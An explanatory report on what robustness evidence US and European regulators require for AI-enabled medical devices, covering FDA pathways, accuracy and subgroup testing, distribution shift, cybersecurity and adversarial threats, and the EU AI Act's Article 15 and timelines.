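# What robustness evidence regulators should demand before clinical AI is deployed

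## How clinical AI reaches patients and three ways it can fail

Clinical AI is software that uses a model trained on data to help diagnose, monitor or treat patients. It marks suspicious areas on scans, checks heart recordings for irregular beats, and moves urgent images to the top of a radiologist's list. A product that meets the legal definition of a medical device is an AI-enabled device, and its maker usually needs a regulator's authorisation before selling it. The evidence for authorisation is mostly average accuracy, often measured on data from past patients. Robustness, a separate property, is how well the device keeps its stated performance when inputs, patients, equipment or users differ from those in its main test. Regulators, makers and researchers disagree about how much proof of robustness a maker should have to supply, and how early.

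The United States has the most complete public record. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. The 4 September 2026 update has 1,614 entries and covers decisions up to 29 June, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. A year-by-year tally in The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* comes to almost the same total. In *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Reuters counted 1,357 through September 2025. About three quarters of the devices are radiology devices.

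These totals are approximate. The FDA finds the devices mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, and it warns in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* that the list is not comprehensive. It also adds old decisions late. IntuitionLabs points out that the list had 691 devices in October 2023, but the September 2026 version has 807 with decision dates up to the same day in October 2023.

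### When software counts as a medical device

The FDA can regulate software only if it fits the definition of a device in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Whether it fits depends largely on its intended use, which is the maker's legal statement of what the product does, for whom and in what setting. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, lists the kinds of software Congress removed from the definition in the 21st Century Cures Act: software for hospital administration, for a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease, for keeping patient records, and for storing, transferring or displaying certain data.

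Congress also excluded from the definition of a medical device some clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. To qualify, the software must let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation. The exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a program that looks for disease on an X-ray is a device, whether it runs on its own or inside the X-ray machine. As of June 2026, according to the same briefing, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device, meaning one whose model produces open-ended text, images or actions instead of a fixed set of outputs.

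### Three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) and class III (high risk). Every device is subject to general controls, such as the duty to report adverse events. Most class I devices need no review before sale. The others generally reach the market by one of three routes.

Premarket approval (PMA) is the most demanding pathway and applies to high-risk devices, such as those that sustain life. The maker must show that the device is safe and effective using evidence about the device itself, not an earlier product.

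510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Act, uses a comparative standard. FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* explains that the maker shows the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The FDA weighs intended use, technological characteristics and performance data, and considers clinical data only "as appropriate".

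De Novo classification is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type, and makers of later products can use 510(k) by naming the first product as their predicate. One De Novo decision can therefore shape the evidence behind many later products of that type.

Between 1995 and 2025, 1,376 of the 1,430 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list (96%) came through 510(k), according to an analysis by the radiologist Pouyan Golshani and co-authors reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. 510(k) is also the quickest route. In *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, which covers 952 devices, the median review took 134 days for a 510(k), 264 for a De Novo request and 349 for a PMA, though only four devices had taken the PMA route.

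A 510(k) does not normally require a prospective study, which enrols patients and then records what happens as the device runs. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, say this is why many AI-enabled devices enter the market with little or no clinical evaluation. The FDA has described scenarios in which a 510(k) may need clinical data, but most makers rely on retrospective tests, which run the device on stored data. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used a language model to extract study designs from 1,227 FDA summaries. The share that described a prospective study stayed at around 10%, while the share that mentioned testing at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50%.

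Trials that measure patient outcomes are rarer still. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature and could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial. Three had evidence on outcomes such as death or hospital readmission. Both counts could be too low, because the FDA's public summaries leave out most of what makers submit and makers can run studies without registering them. But the gap between the number of devices cleared and the number tested is so wide that missing records probably explain only a little of it.

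### What an accuracy figure measures

A hypothetical device is designed to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its maker tests it on stored images from 1,000 patients, 100 of whom had a collapsed lung according to a panel of radiologists.

| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device flags the image | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Device does not flag it | 10 | 810 | 820 |
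| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the device flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the device does not flag, here 810 of 900, also 90%. Half of the 180 flags are still false alarms, because patients without a collapsed lung outnumber those with one by nine to one.

Both figures depend on a cut-off that the maker chooses. The device gives each image a score between 0 and 1 and flags the image when the score passes the cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more collapsed lungs but raises more false alarms. To describe a device without fixing the cut-off, makers report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a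 collapsed lung gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without one. The test contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. If the device ranks 85,500 of them correctly, its AUROC is 0.95. Random guessing would give 0.5.

A different 1,000 patients would have produced slightly different numbers, and a confidence interval shows that uncertainty. If the maker repeated the test many times on fresh samples, about 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true value. The interval is roughly 83% to 94% for sensitivity and 88% to 92% for specificity. The specificity interval is narrower because it is based on 900 patients instead of 100. Both intervals apply to future patients only if those patients come from the same source as the test patients and their images reach the device in the same way. Otherwise, the device's true sensitivity and specificity may fall outside the intervals, however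 narrow they are.

### Three failures behind the same score

Adversarial manipulation is a deliberate change to inputs, training data or instructions meant to make a device give a wrong output. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 and a patient's X-ray scores 0.7. Someone with access to the hospital's image archive could search for a pixel change, perhaps too faint for a radiologist to notice, that lowers the score to 0.4 and removes the flag. If the device also uses the patient's age or symptoms, a false entry in the record might have the same effect. How worried to be depends on the threat model, a statement of who might attack, what access they have and what they want.

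The 90% sensitivity was measured on unaltered images from ordinary care, so it doesn't show how well the device would withstand an attacker who searches for an image on which it fails. Two devices with identical results on the 1,000 patients could differ greatly in how small a change can flip the output.

Distribution shift, which can occur without anyone intending harm, is a difference between the data used to build and test a device and the data it receives in use, for instance because a hospital has another make of scanner or treats older patients. When the difference, or a loss of performance, develops over time at a place that already uses the device, it is usually called drift. Suppose that 5 of the 100 patients with a collapsed lung had their X-ray on a portable machine at the bedside, and that the device missed all five. Its overall sensitivity is still 90%, but it might be close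 to useless in an intensive care unit that uses only portable machines. Even detecting all five would not show that the device is reliable on portable X-rays, because with so few patients the confidence interval for its sensitivity reaches down to roughly 50%.

A device's flags can be less reliable in a new population even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In a clinic where 1 patient in 100 has a collapsed lung, the same device would correctly flag 9 of every 1,000 patients and wrongly flag 99. Only one flag in twelve would be right, compared with one in two in the maker's test, and staff may stop paying attention to them.

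External validation, which means testing on patients from institutions that supplied no development data, addresses part of this problem. Li and colleagues recorded growth in testing at several sites. Such testing gives weaker assurance than external validation because some of the sites may also have supplied the training images.

An unanticipated failure is a harmful error that the maker neither listed in its risk analysis nor tested for. The X-ray device might flag the right patient but draw its marker on the wrong lung. If the maker scored each image only as flagged or unflagged, every such case counts toward the 90% as a success. Sonio Detect, software for prenatal ultrasound, has drawn a similar complaint. Reuters describes an unconfirmed report to the FDA that it "wrongly labels fetal structures". The report mentions no harm to a patient, and the owner, Samsung Medison, said it indicated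 no safety issue.

Rare errors can also be missed by chance in a test of this size. If an error never appears in 1,000 patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, by a standard rule that divides three by the number of patients. At that rate, a hospital group that takes 200,000 chest X-rays a year could see 600 cases annually. This upper limit applies only if someone checked for the error during the test.

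These failures overlap, since a new scanner can trigger an error that nobody had listed, but they call for different work. A maker can collect images from a scanner it has thought of and pay people to attack its product, but it cannot write a specific test for an error it has not imagined. Much of the disagreement about such errors is about what should happen after release.

### Evidence before and after authorisation

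Premarket evidence is what a maker gathers before authorisation, such as the test on 1,000 patients. Postmarket evidence comes from the device in use and includes reports of malfunctions and injuries, recalls, and measurements of accuracy in working hospitals. According to Medical Device Network, the FDA has acknowledged that retrospective tests and static benchmarks help establish a baseline but are not designed to predict behaviour in changing real-world conditions. The Paragon Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) argues that premarket validation is necessary but insufficient for AI, because some unpredictable behaviour takes time to appear. In December 2026, ECRI (2026), a health-care safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in real-world use.

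Patients bear the risk while postmarket evidence accumulates. Relying on this evidence also fits poorly with how the FDA reviews devices. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency judges a product at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, whereas makers of AI-enabled devices expect to update their models. The FDA accommodates updates mainly through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which it authorises together with the device. The maker can then carry out the listed updates without a new submission. About one in ten of the AI-enabled devices cleared in 2025 had a PCCP, according to figures from IntuitionLabs.

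### Which requirements bind a maker

Whether a maker can decline a demand for robustness evidence depends on the demand's legal form. Acts of Congress and the regulations under them rank highest. Since 2022, for example, the law has required makers of internet-capable devices with software to maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity, and to submit a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities found after release. These requirements will often apply to AI-enabled devices, but they don't set an accuracy figure for altered images.

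Special controls are also binding, but each set applies to only one type of moderate-risk device. The FDA sets them when it classifies that type, and they often specify particular tests. PolicyRisk's *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground* summarises an order on radiological detection and diagnosis software, a category close to the invented X-ray device. The order sets requirements for design verification and labelling, which a device of that type must meet to avoid automatic assignment to class III. The FDA can publish an order well after it makes the decision. The order in the Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026) took effect on 17 June 2026, but the classification had applied since 24 February 2023.

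FDA guidance ranks lower. It sets out the agency's recommendations, such as those issued for AI-related PCCPs in August 2025, but a maker may satisfy the law in some other way. Ignoring guidance is still risky, because the maker must then persuade reviewers that its alternative is good enough.

Consensus standards are technical documents that committees of engineers, companies and public bodies agree on through organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization. The FDA keeps a list of those it recognises and last announced changes to it in August 2026, according to its *CDRH New* log (2026). A maker can support a submission by declaring that its device conforms to a recognised standard. Conformity is voluntary unless a law, regulation or special control requires it, so makers can remain free to skip a good robustness test years after it is published in a standard.

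## What the FDA asks makers to show

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, dated 7 January 2025, gives the fullest account of the robustness evidence that US reviewers want. It applies to 510(k), De Novo and PMA submissions and covers topics from collecting training data to monitoring devices in hospitals. Like other FDA guidance, it does not bind makers. Each page also carries the notice "Not for Implementation" because the FDA has not issued a final version.

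The FDA has made slow progress on this guidance. It had planned to publish the draft by the end of September 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version only on the B-list, which is for documents the agency will publish "as resources permit". On 1 October 2026 the agency moved it to its top priorities for the next twelve months (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026). Those priorities also include a first draft of guidance on generative AI, on which the agency had issued a discussion paper in August (FDA, 2026). As of early December, the FDA does not appear to have published a final version of the 2025 draft.

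Two major trade associations argued that the draft partly duplicates existing FDA guidance, according to *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* (McCarty, 2025).

### Where the test data come from

AI developers often use the word "validation" for the stage when they tune a model. The FDA uses it to mean objective evidence that the finished device consistently does what its intended use requires, and it asks makers to avoid the developers' meaning in submissions. A good score on a developer's "validation set" may therefore not be evidence of validation in the FDA's sense.

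The FDA generally recommends external validation at other hospitals. Makers should name each site, say when the data were collected, and explain how they kept the test data from the developers. If test patients also appear in the training data, a model can score well by memorising their cases.

Testing on data from other hospitals can also expose shortcuts. The FDA mentions skin photographs in which a ruler lies beside the melanomas. A model trained on them can learn to use the ruler to identify melanoma, and it will keep scoring well on any test set where melanomas were also photographed with rulers.

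The FDA considers a single test site generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites or health systems may be appropriate. But if a device performs badly at one hospital in ten, a maker that picked three hospitals at random would have a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of missing every bad one. It would need 29 hospitals for a 95% chance of including at least one such hospital. In practice, makers depend on hospitals that agree to share data, and these may resemble one another more than a random sample would.

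Makers can also make a device look more accurate than it is by removing difficult cases. The FDA recommends processing test data only in ways that match real use, and it warns about built-in quality filters that reject poor images before they reach the model. Some rejected images may be good pictures of difficult cases. Suppose the hypothetical X-ray device gains a filter that rejects the images of 10 of the 100 patients with a collapsed lung, and the model then flags 81 of the other 90. Its sensitivity is 90% if the rejected cases are left out. The FDA recommends a worst-case analysis that counts every rejected case as a failure, which lowers the figure to 81%.

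The score also depends on who decided the right answers. For a device tested against a panel of radiologists, the FDA asks how many took part, what information they had, whether they judged independently and how much they disagreed.

### Subgroups, pass marks and changed conditions

An overall score can hide poor performance in some cases, as it did when the X-ray device missed all five collapsed lungs imaged on portable machines. The FDA therefore recommends that makers report results separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, hospital and equipment and, where relevant, by device settings and user skill.

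The FDA expects a maker to include enough patients in a subgroup for a statistically firm conclusion only if the maker makes a specific claim about that subgroup. Otherwise it asks the maker to try to include "reasonable numbers". To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, a maker needs roughly 140 patients who have the condition. If one patient in ten has a collapsed lung, that means about 1,400 X-rays from portable machines alone, and as many again for each further subgroup. The number of X-rays needed probably explains the FDA's leniency, but a maker could follow the recommendation and still not know whether its device works on portable machines.

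An acceptance criterion is the pass mark for a test, fixed before anyone runs the test. The FDA wants makers to compare it with the less favorable end of the confidence interval, because the measured value alone doesn't account for chance. The X-ray device's interval for sensitivity was roughly 83% to 94%, so its lower end would pass a mark of 80% but fail one of 85%. The FDA sets no general pass mark. The maker proposes one and justifies it clinically, for instance from published studies, and the reviewers decide whether it is good enough.

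These tests mostly use data as hospitals recorded them. A stress test instead changes one condition on purpose, such as image noise or the wording of a question, and measures the change in performance. The FDA's main recommendation on this is a single sentence, which recommends that makers assess robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use", as appropriate to the risk. In an appendix, the agency notes that image models can be sensitive to rotation, lighting and random noise, especially when the software runs on an ordinary smartphone and uses its camera. But it doesn't specify how far to rotate an image, how much noise to add, or how large a fall in accuracy is acceptable.

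The appendix has more detail on precision studies, which measure how much a device's output varies when someone repeats a measurement on the same patient. Repeatability is the agreement between measurements under the same conditions, and reproducibility is the agreement when the operator or equipment changes. Makers can summarise the variation as a standard deviation or a percentage of the average value. A precision study doesn't compare the output with the patient's true condition, so a device that makes the same mistake every time would do well.

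Performance can also vary with the user. Many devices advise a clinician, so the FDA recommends evaluating how the clinician and device perform together. In radiology this usually means a reader study, in which clinicians interpret the same kind of images with and without the device. Unlike a test of the software alone, a reader study can show whether clinicians ignore correct flags or accept wrong ones.

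### Risk files, labels and monitoring plans

The FDA asks makers to submit a risk management file that identifies hazards in normal use and when something goes wrong, estimates the risks and explains how the maker controls them. It refers them to ISO 14971, the general standard for medical device risk management, and to AAMI CR34971, a companion document on machine learning. It also asks them to consider what happens when users misunderstand or never see important information. This process can uncover failures that a test of average accuracy would miss, but not failures that no one anticipates.

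The FDA recommends that the label describe the test data, the device's performance in important subgroups, and all known limitations. For example, users may benefit from knowing that the training data contained only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. The agency also warns that disclosing a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it. A maker whose device performs badly in one group of patients may therefore have to fix the problem or narrow the intended use.

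To deal with drift, the FDA describes a monitoring plan in which the maker watches for:

- shifts in patient demographics, disease prevalence or input data;
- missing, duplicated or corrupted records;
- changes in how people use the device.

The plan should also explain how the maker will correct a decline in performance and inform users. But the FDA generally doesn't require a plan for a 510(k) unless the special controls for that device type include one. It may require one as a special control after a De Novo request, or as a condition of a PMA. Since nearly all AI-enabled devices come through 510(k), most makers can choose whether to submit a plan. They must still report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but the people responsible for reporting may not notice a gradual loss of accuracy.

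### Attacks on the model

In the cybersecurity section of the draft, the FDA lists seven AI risks that an attacker could cause or worsen. The examples in this table apply them to the hypothetical X-ray device.

| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone adds mislabelled X-rays to the training data, and the model learns to miss some collapsed lungs. |
| Model inversion or theft | Someone sends the device many images and uses its answers to copy the model or infer details about it. |
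| Model evasion | Someone alters a patient's X-ray so that the device no longer flags it. |
| Data leakage | Someone exploits a security flaw to read patients' images. |
| Overfitting | Someone makes the model fit its training data too closely, and it then copes badly with altered images. |
| Model bias | Someone manipulates the training data so that the device works less well for one group of patients. |
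| Performance drift | Someone gradually changes the images that reach the device, and its accuracy declines. |

Overfitting, bias and drift are also common without any attacker, so a maker needs the ordinary tests for them as well.

The FDA asks makers to add AI-specific material to their cybersecurity risk management report, threat model, risk assessment and label. They should also supply a "security use case view", which shows how the system behaves when security matters, and describe how they control access, encrypt data and remove patients' identities. Finally, they should explain why their cybersecurity testing suits the model's risks. That testing should include at least fuzz and penetration testing.

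Fuzz testing feeds malformed or unexpected data to a program to see whether it crashes or misbehaves. In penetration testing, people try to break into the system. Both are useful, but neither necessarily measures resistance to evasion. An X-ray with a faint, carefully chosen change to its pixels is a valid file, so fuzz testing may never produce one. Penetration testers might get into the image archive without checking how the model responds to a manipulated image. An evasion test would have someone search for harmful changes within a stated limit and report how many collapsed lungs the device still flags.

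The draft names no such adversarial test and sets no pass mark for one. Its suggestions about evasion mostly concern defences. One is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on manipulated examples so that it learns to resist them. The FDA notes that this can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs and wants makers to explain how they handled the trade-off. Another defence is to check that inputs fit expected patterns, though a faint change might go undetected.

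The FDA suggests cryptographic hashes, among other defences, against data poisoning. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one pixel of an image almost certainly changes its code. Hashes can therefore be used to detect changes made to a training image after the maker recorded its code, but not changes made earlier or wrong labels that the maker had accepted as genuine.

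Reviewers still have some discretion to ask for more evidence. A maker that lists evasion in its threat model has to explain how its tests address evasion, which would be hard to do with a fuzz test alone. But whether anyone asks for more than that depends on the reviewer.

### Cybersecurity law and standards

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is the binding part of this system. It requires makers of internet-capable devices to have security processes, vulnerability plans, and a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of the software's components. According to the security company Blue Goat Cyber, the FDA can put a submission on hold during its initial screening if the required information is missing. The inventory helps a maker find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects its product, but it doesn't show how the model responds to an altered X-ray.

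The FDA's current general recommendations are in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which replaced a June 2025 version on 3 February 2026. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance to align with quality management* (2026) explains that the FDA classed the new document as Level 2 guidance, a category for minor changes and clarifications. Al-Faruque's *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (2026) reported that the agency had replaced references to its old quality system regulation with references to the new one. The reissue was therefore a legal update, with no sign of a new test for AI models. The AI draft still refers to the 2023 edition, which the FDA has since replaced twice.

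The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which develops standards for medical technology, gives more specialised advice in its consensus report CR515, *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning* (2025). The report covers threats from data collection through to maintenance. According to Blue Goat Cyber, these include poisoning, evasion, copying of the model and membership inference. Membership inference means working out whether a particular patient's data helped to train the model. Makers are meant to use the report with an existing AAMI standard on security risk management, and to treat the model and the history of its data as needing protection.

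The FDA added the report CR515 to its recognised standards effective 19 February 2026, as Arnett reported in a magazine for hospital technology managers. AAMI (2026) described CR515 as a way to fill gaps in industry guidance. Conformity remains voluntary, and declaring that a product conforms does not certify that it can withstand an attack.

Even so, reviewers seem to be taking these threats more seriously. In *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the law firm Hogan Lovells describes a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's cybersecurity questions about AI-enabled devices, including questions about data poisoning. Some went to makers of products that don't connect to the internet and have, for instance, only a USB port. This is the impression of one firm that advises makers, so it is weak evidence of how common such questions are overall. But it suggests that voluntary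 recommendations can affect reviews before the FDA finalises them.

### A binding example from radiology

Special controls can turn recommendations into requirements. The June 2026 order in the Federal Register sets them for radiology software that produces measurements from images and has a PCCP. It originated with a single product. In September 2022 the company Caption Health asked the FDA to classify its software for estimating ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. The FDA placed the device type in class II five months later. A maker of such software must provide:

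- a detailed description of the algorithms, including their inputs, outputs and limitations;
- a detailed description of the training data, including how people annotated it and which important groups it contains;
- protocols and results of performance tests that use objective measures and data independent of the training and development data;
- enough test cases from important groups, such as patients with other diseases or images taken in different ways, to estimate performance and confidence intervals for each group;
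- software verification, validation and hazard analysis;
- a record of the planned updates, the methods for developing and testing them, their risks and the ways of reducing those risks.

The order gives examples of objective measures, which differ in how sensitive they are to particular errors. The Dice coefficient measures how well the software's outline of an organ overlaps with an expert's. It is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. If each outline encloses 1,000 pixels and they share 900, the result is 1,800 ÷ 2,000, or 0.9. The Hausdorff distance is the greatest distance from any point on one outline to the nearest point on the other. If the software also marked a few stray pixels in a far corner, the Dice coefficient would hardly change, but the Hausdorff distance would increase sharply.

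A Bland–Altman plot shows the difference between the software's measurement and the reference measurement for each patient. Suppose the software overestimates ejection fraction by one percentage point on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of six points. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of the software's measurements will be between 11 points too low and 13 points too high. Although the average error is small, the errors for some patients could affect their treatment.

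The order requires a maker to include enough cases to estimate performance in each important group. The 2025 draft is less strict, recommending only reasonable numbers when the maker makes no specific claim. But the order doesn't say how narrow the confidence intervals must be. It also doesn't require test data from other hospitals, so independent data could mean different patients from the hospital that supplied the training images.

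The order sets no numerical pass mark and requires no cybersecurity test, adversarial test or plan for monitoring accuracy after release. The FDA identified three risks for this device type: inaccurate output, updates that make the output inaccurate, and users who misunderstand the updates. It did not list deliberate attacks, although Section 524B may apply separately to the same product.

The labelling requirements are more demanding. Makers must describe the patients and imaging equipment they tested the device on, report results with confidence intervals, and list situations in which it may fail, such as poor image quality or certain groups of patients. They must also explain each update made under the PCCP and keep a version history. This information could help a hospital spot a mismatch with its own scanners or patients before it buys the software.

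So far they have helped very few hospitals, because the order covers little of the market. *FDA Product Code QVD*, an entry in a database of device clearances, listed only one product of this type in May 2026, made by Caption Health.

### What public summaries disclose

The FDA publishes a summary for most authorisations, and a 510(k) summary must be detailed enough to explain why the device is substantially equivalent to its predicate. Makers can leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

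In its 2025 draft, the FDA recommends that summaries for AI-enabled devices include the type of model and its limitations, the size and source of the datasets, and the demographics of the patients. Makers should also explain how they kept the test data independent, how uncertain the model's predictions are, and how they will update the model. The FDA encourages them to put much of this in a model card, a short structured description of a model's purpose, performance and limits. The suggested card has space for known biases, failure modes and cybersecurity risks. Both the card and its format are optional, and the recommended summary contents do not include results from stress tests or attacks.

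The FDA's sample summary, for fictional software that screens heart recordings for "Disease X", shows how little a reader might learn about security. It describes the clinical test in some detail. The maker used stored records from 25,000 patients in five US health systems, with recordings from four models of machine, and excluded patients with pacemakers. The summary covers cybersecurity testing in one sentence, which states that testing took place and that the maker provided documentation in line with FDA guidance. A hospital couldn't tell from this whether anyone had tried to fool the model or whether they had succeeded.

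The sample gives a positive predictive value of 56%, meaning that 56% of the patients flagged had Disease X. That figure comes from development data in which 20% of patients had the disease. In a screening programme where 1% had it, only about 5% of the flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

Li and colleagues found that device summaries now mention testing at several sites more often. But hospitals still can't tell from many summaries whether the maker tested the device at more than one site.

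### Who reviews the evidence

The FDA has set few pass marks, so its reviewers have to make many decisions themselves, such as whether three hospitals are enough for a particular device, whether a subgroup is too small, and whether the security tests cover altered images. These decisions require people who understand both machine learning and medicine.

Reuters reported that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one FDA unit left in 2025. This doesn't show that reviews became less thorough. Lawyers at Hogan Lovells have seen more questions from the FDA about cybersecurity, which suggests the opposite in that area. But noticing that a maker left out an important test is harder than asking about one it submitted, and the loss of specialists is most likely to hurt the FDA's ability to notice such omissions.

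## What European, British and other regulators ask for

In the European Union, organisations called notified bodies review medical devices, rather than a central agency like the FDA. National authorities approve these bodies to check devices against the law. Under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which took effect in 2021, the maker of all but the lowest-risk devices must hire a notified body. If the body is satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the maker can put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU. National authorities had designated 51 notified bodies by October 2025, according to MedTech Dive. A parallel regulation, the IVDR, covers laboratory tests.

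### Clinical evidence under the device regulation

The MDR sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Its Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. The hypothetical X-ray device would therefore need a notified body to assess it.

Every maker must carry out a clinical evaluation. For software, 2020 guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national regulators, divides it into three parts. The maker of the X-ray device would first show, usually from published research, that the signs its software looks for indicate a collapsed lung. It would then show that the software detects those signs accurately and reliably, and finally that the results hold for the intended patients in the intended setting. Stored images are often enough for this, so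 a CE mark, like a 510(k), doesn't imply that the maker ran a prospective study.

The MDR sets stricter requirements after release than the FDA, which usually leaves monitoring plans optional. Every maker must have a plan for collecting and analysing data from use. It must also plan to gather new clinical data on the device, known as postmarket clinical follow-up, or justify not doing so. Makers of class IIa devices must update a safety report at least every two years, and makers of class IIb and III devices every year. But the MDR doesn't specify how often a maker should remeasure accuracy, or how large a fall should trigger action.

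Outsiders can check less of this evidence in the EU than in the United States. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, so a hospital may have to ask the maker of a class IIa product how it was tested.

The MDR also contains general requirements for reliable software and protection against unauthorised access, but none is specific to AI. In its joint guidance with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board, MDCG (2025) acknowledged that the two device regulations "do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems".

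### What Article 15 requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is meant to fill that gap. Its robustness requirements are mainly in Article 15, and the European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the official text. The maker of a high-risk AI system must:

- achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and maintain it throughout the system's life;
- state the level of accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use;
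- make the system "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise in the system or around it;
- control feedback loops if the system keeps learning after release, so that biased outputs do not distort what it learns next;
- make the system resilient to unauthorised third parties who exploit its vulnerabilities to change its use, outputs or performance.

The last duty requires the maker, where appropriate, to take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. Model poisoning means tampering with a ready-made component that the developer uses, such as a general image model downloaded from the internet. The X-ray with faintly altered pixels is an adversarial example.

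The FDA's draft guidance lists similar attacks but is more specific about evidence. It calls for fuzz and penetration testing and an explanation from makers of why their tests suit the model. Article 15 mostly covers what the finished system must withstand and which defences it needs. Once it applies, however, it will bind makers, unlike the FDA draft.

Neither text specifies which attack to run, how strong it should be or how many errors are acceptable. A maker could use the words "where appropriate" to argue that nobody would plausibly attack its product. It is also unclear whether "unauthorised third party" covers a hospital employee who alters images they are allowed to edit.

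Article 15 covers distribution shift less fully than attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) distinguishes adversarial robustness from natural robustness, which often concerns shift. The article's closest match to natural robustness is its duty about errors, faults and inconsistencies. But a new scanner model that works properly is not obviously any of these, even if it halves the software's sensitivity.

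Other articles partly address this. Article 10 requires training and test data that sufficiently represent the intended patients and take account of the setting where the system will run. Article 9 requires makers to test against metrics and thresholds they set beforehand. This makes acceptance criteria mandatory, though makers still choose the numbers. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the robustness and cybersecurity the maker tested for, and known circumstances that could affect them. If makers follow it properly, a European hospital could learn more about security testing from the instructions than from the FDA's sample summary.

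A maker selling in both the EU and the US also has to be careful with the term "validation data", because the AI Act uses it in the developers' sense, which the FDA asks makers to avoid.

### How the two EU laws fit together

According to MDCG, an AI-enabled device is high-risk under the AI Act if the AI is itself a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device must be assessed by a notified body under the MDR or IVDR. Nearly all AI software in class IIa or above therefore qualifies. Class I software does not, and neither do tools that a hospital builds for its own use under the MDR's in-house exemption. A hospital could build its own version of the X-ray software and use it on the same patients without the high-risk duties that would apply to a commercial maker.

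The guidance encourages makers to meet both laws with one quality system and one set of technical documents. Its account of risk management covers "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks, including risks to robustness. For unforeseen failures, it relies mainly on monitoring after release and on the automatic event logs that the AI Act requires. Logs could help investigators reconstruct how the X-ray device marked the wrong lung, but only after someone notices the mistake.

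MDCG wants makers' data to represent patients' characteristics, the environment of use and the measurement inputs well enough for the results to generalise. The data should also help makers find circumstances and subgroups in which the model may underperform, including over time. These expectations are close to the FDA's recommendations on subgroups. They are no more precise about sample sizes, and the guidance isn't legally binding.

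### When the duties begin

Article 15 does not yet apply to medical devices. The original AI Act set 2 August 2027 as the start date for them, but an amending regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), moved it to 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new date. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Legislators justified the delay mainly by the lack of technical standards and of national authorities ready to enforce the rules.

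Some devices will be exempt for longer. If a maker lawfully sells at least one unit of a type and model before the August 2028 deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it makes a significant design change. AI makers often update their products, so many products will eventually lose the exemption. But the rule also gives makers a reason to launch before the deadline and then put off improvements that would bring the whole product under Article 15.

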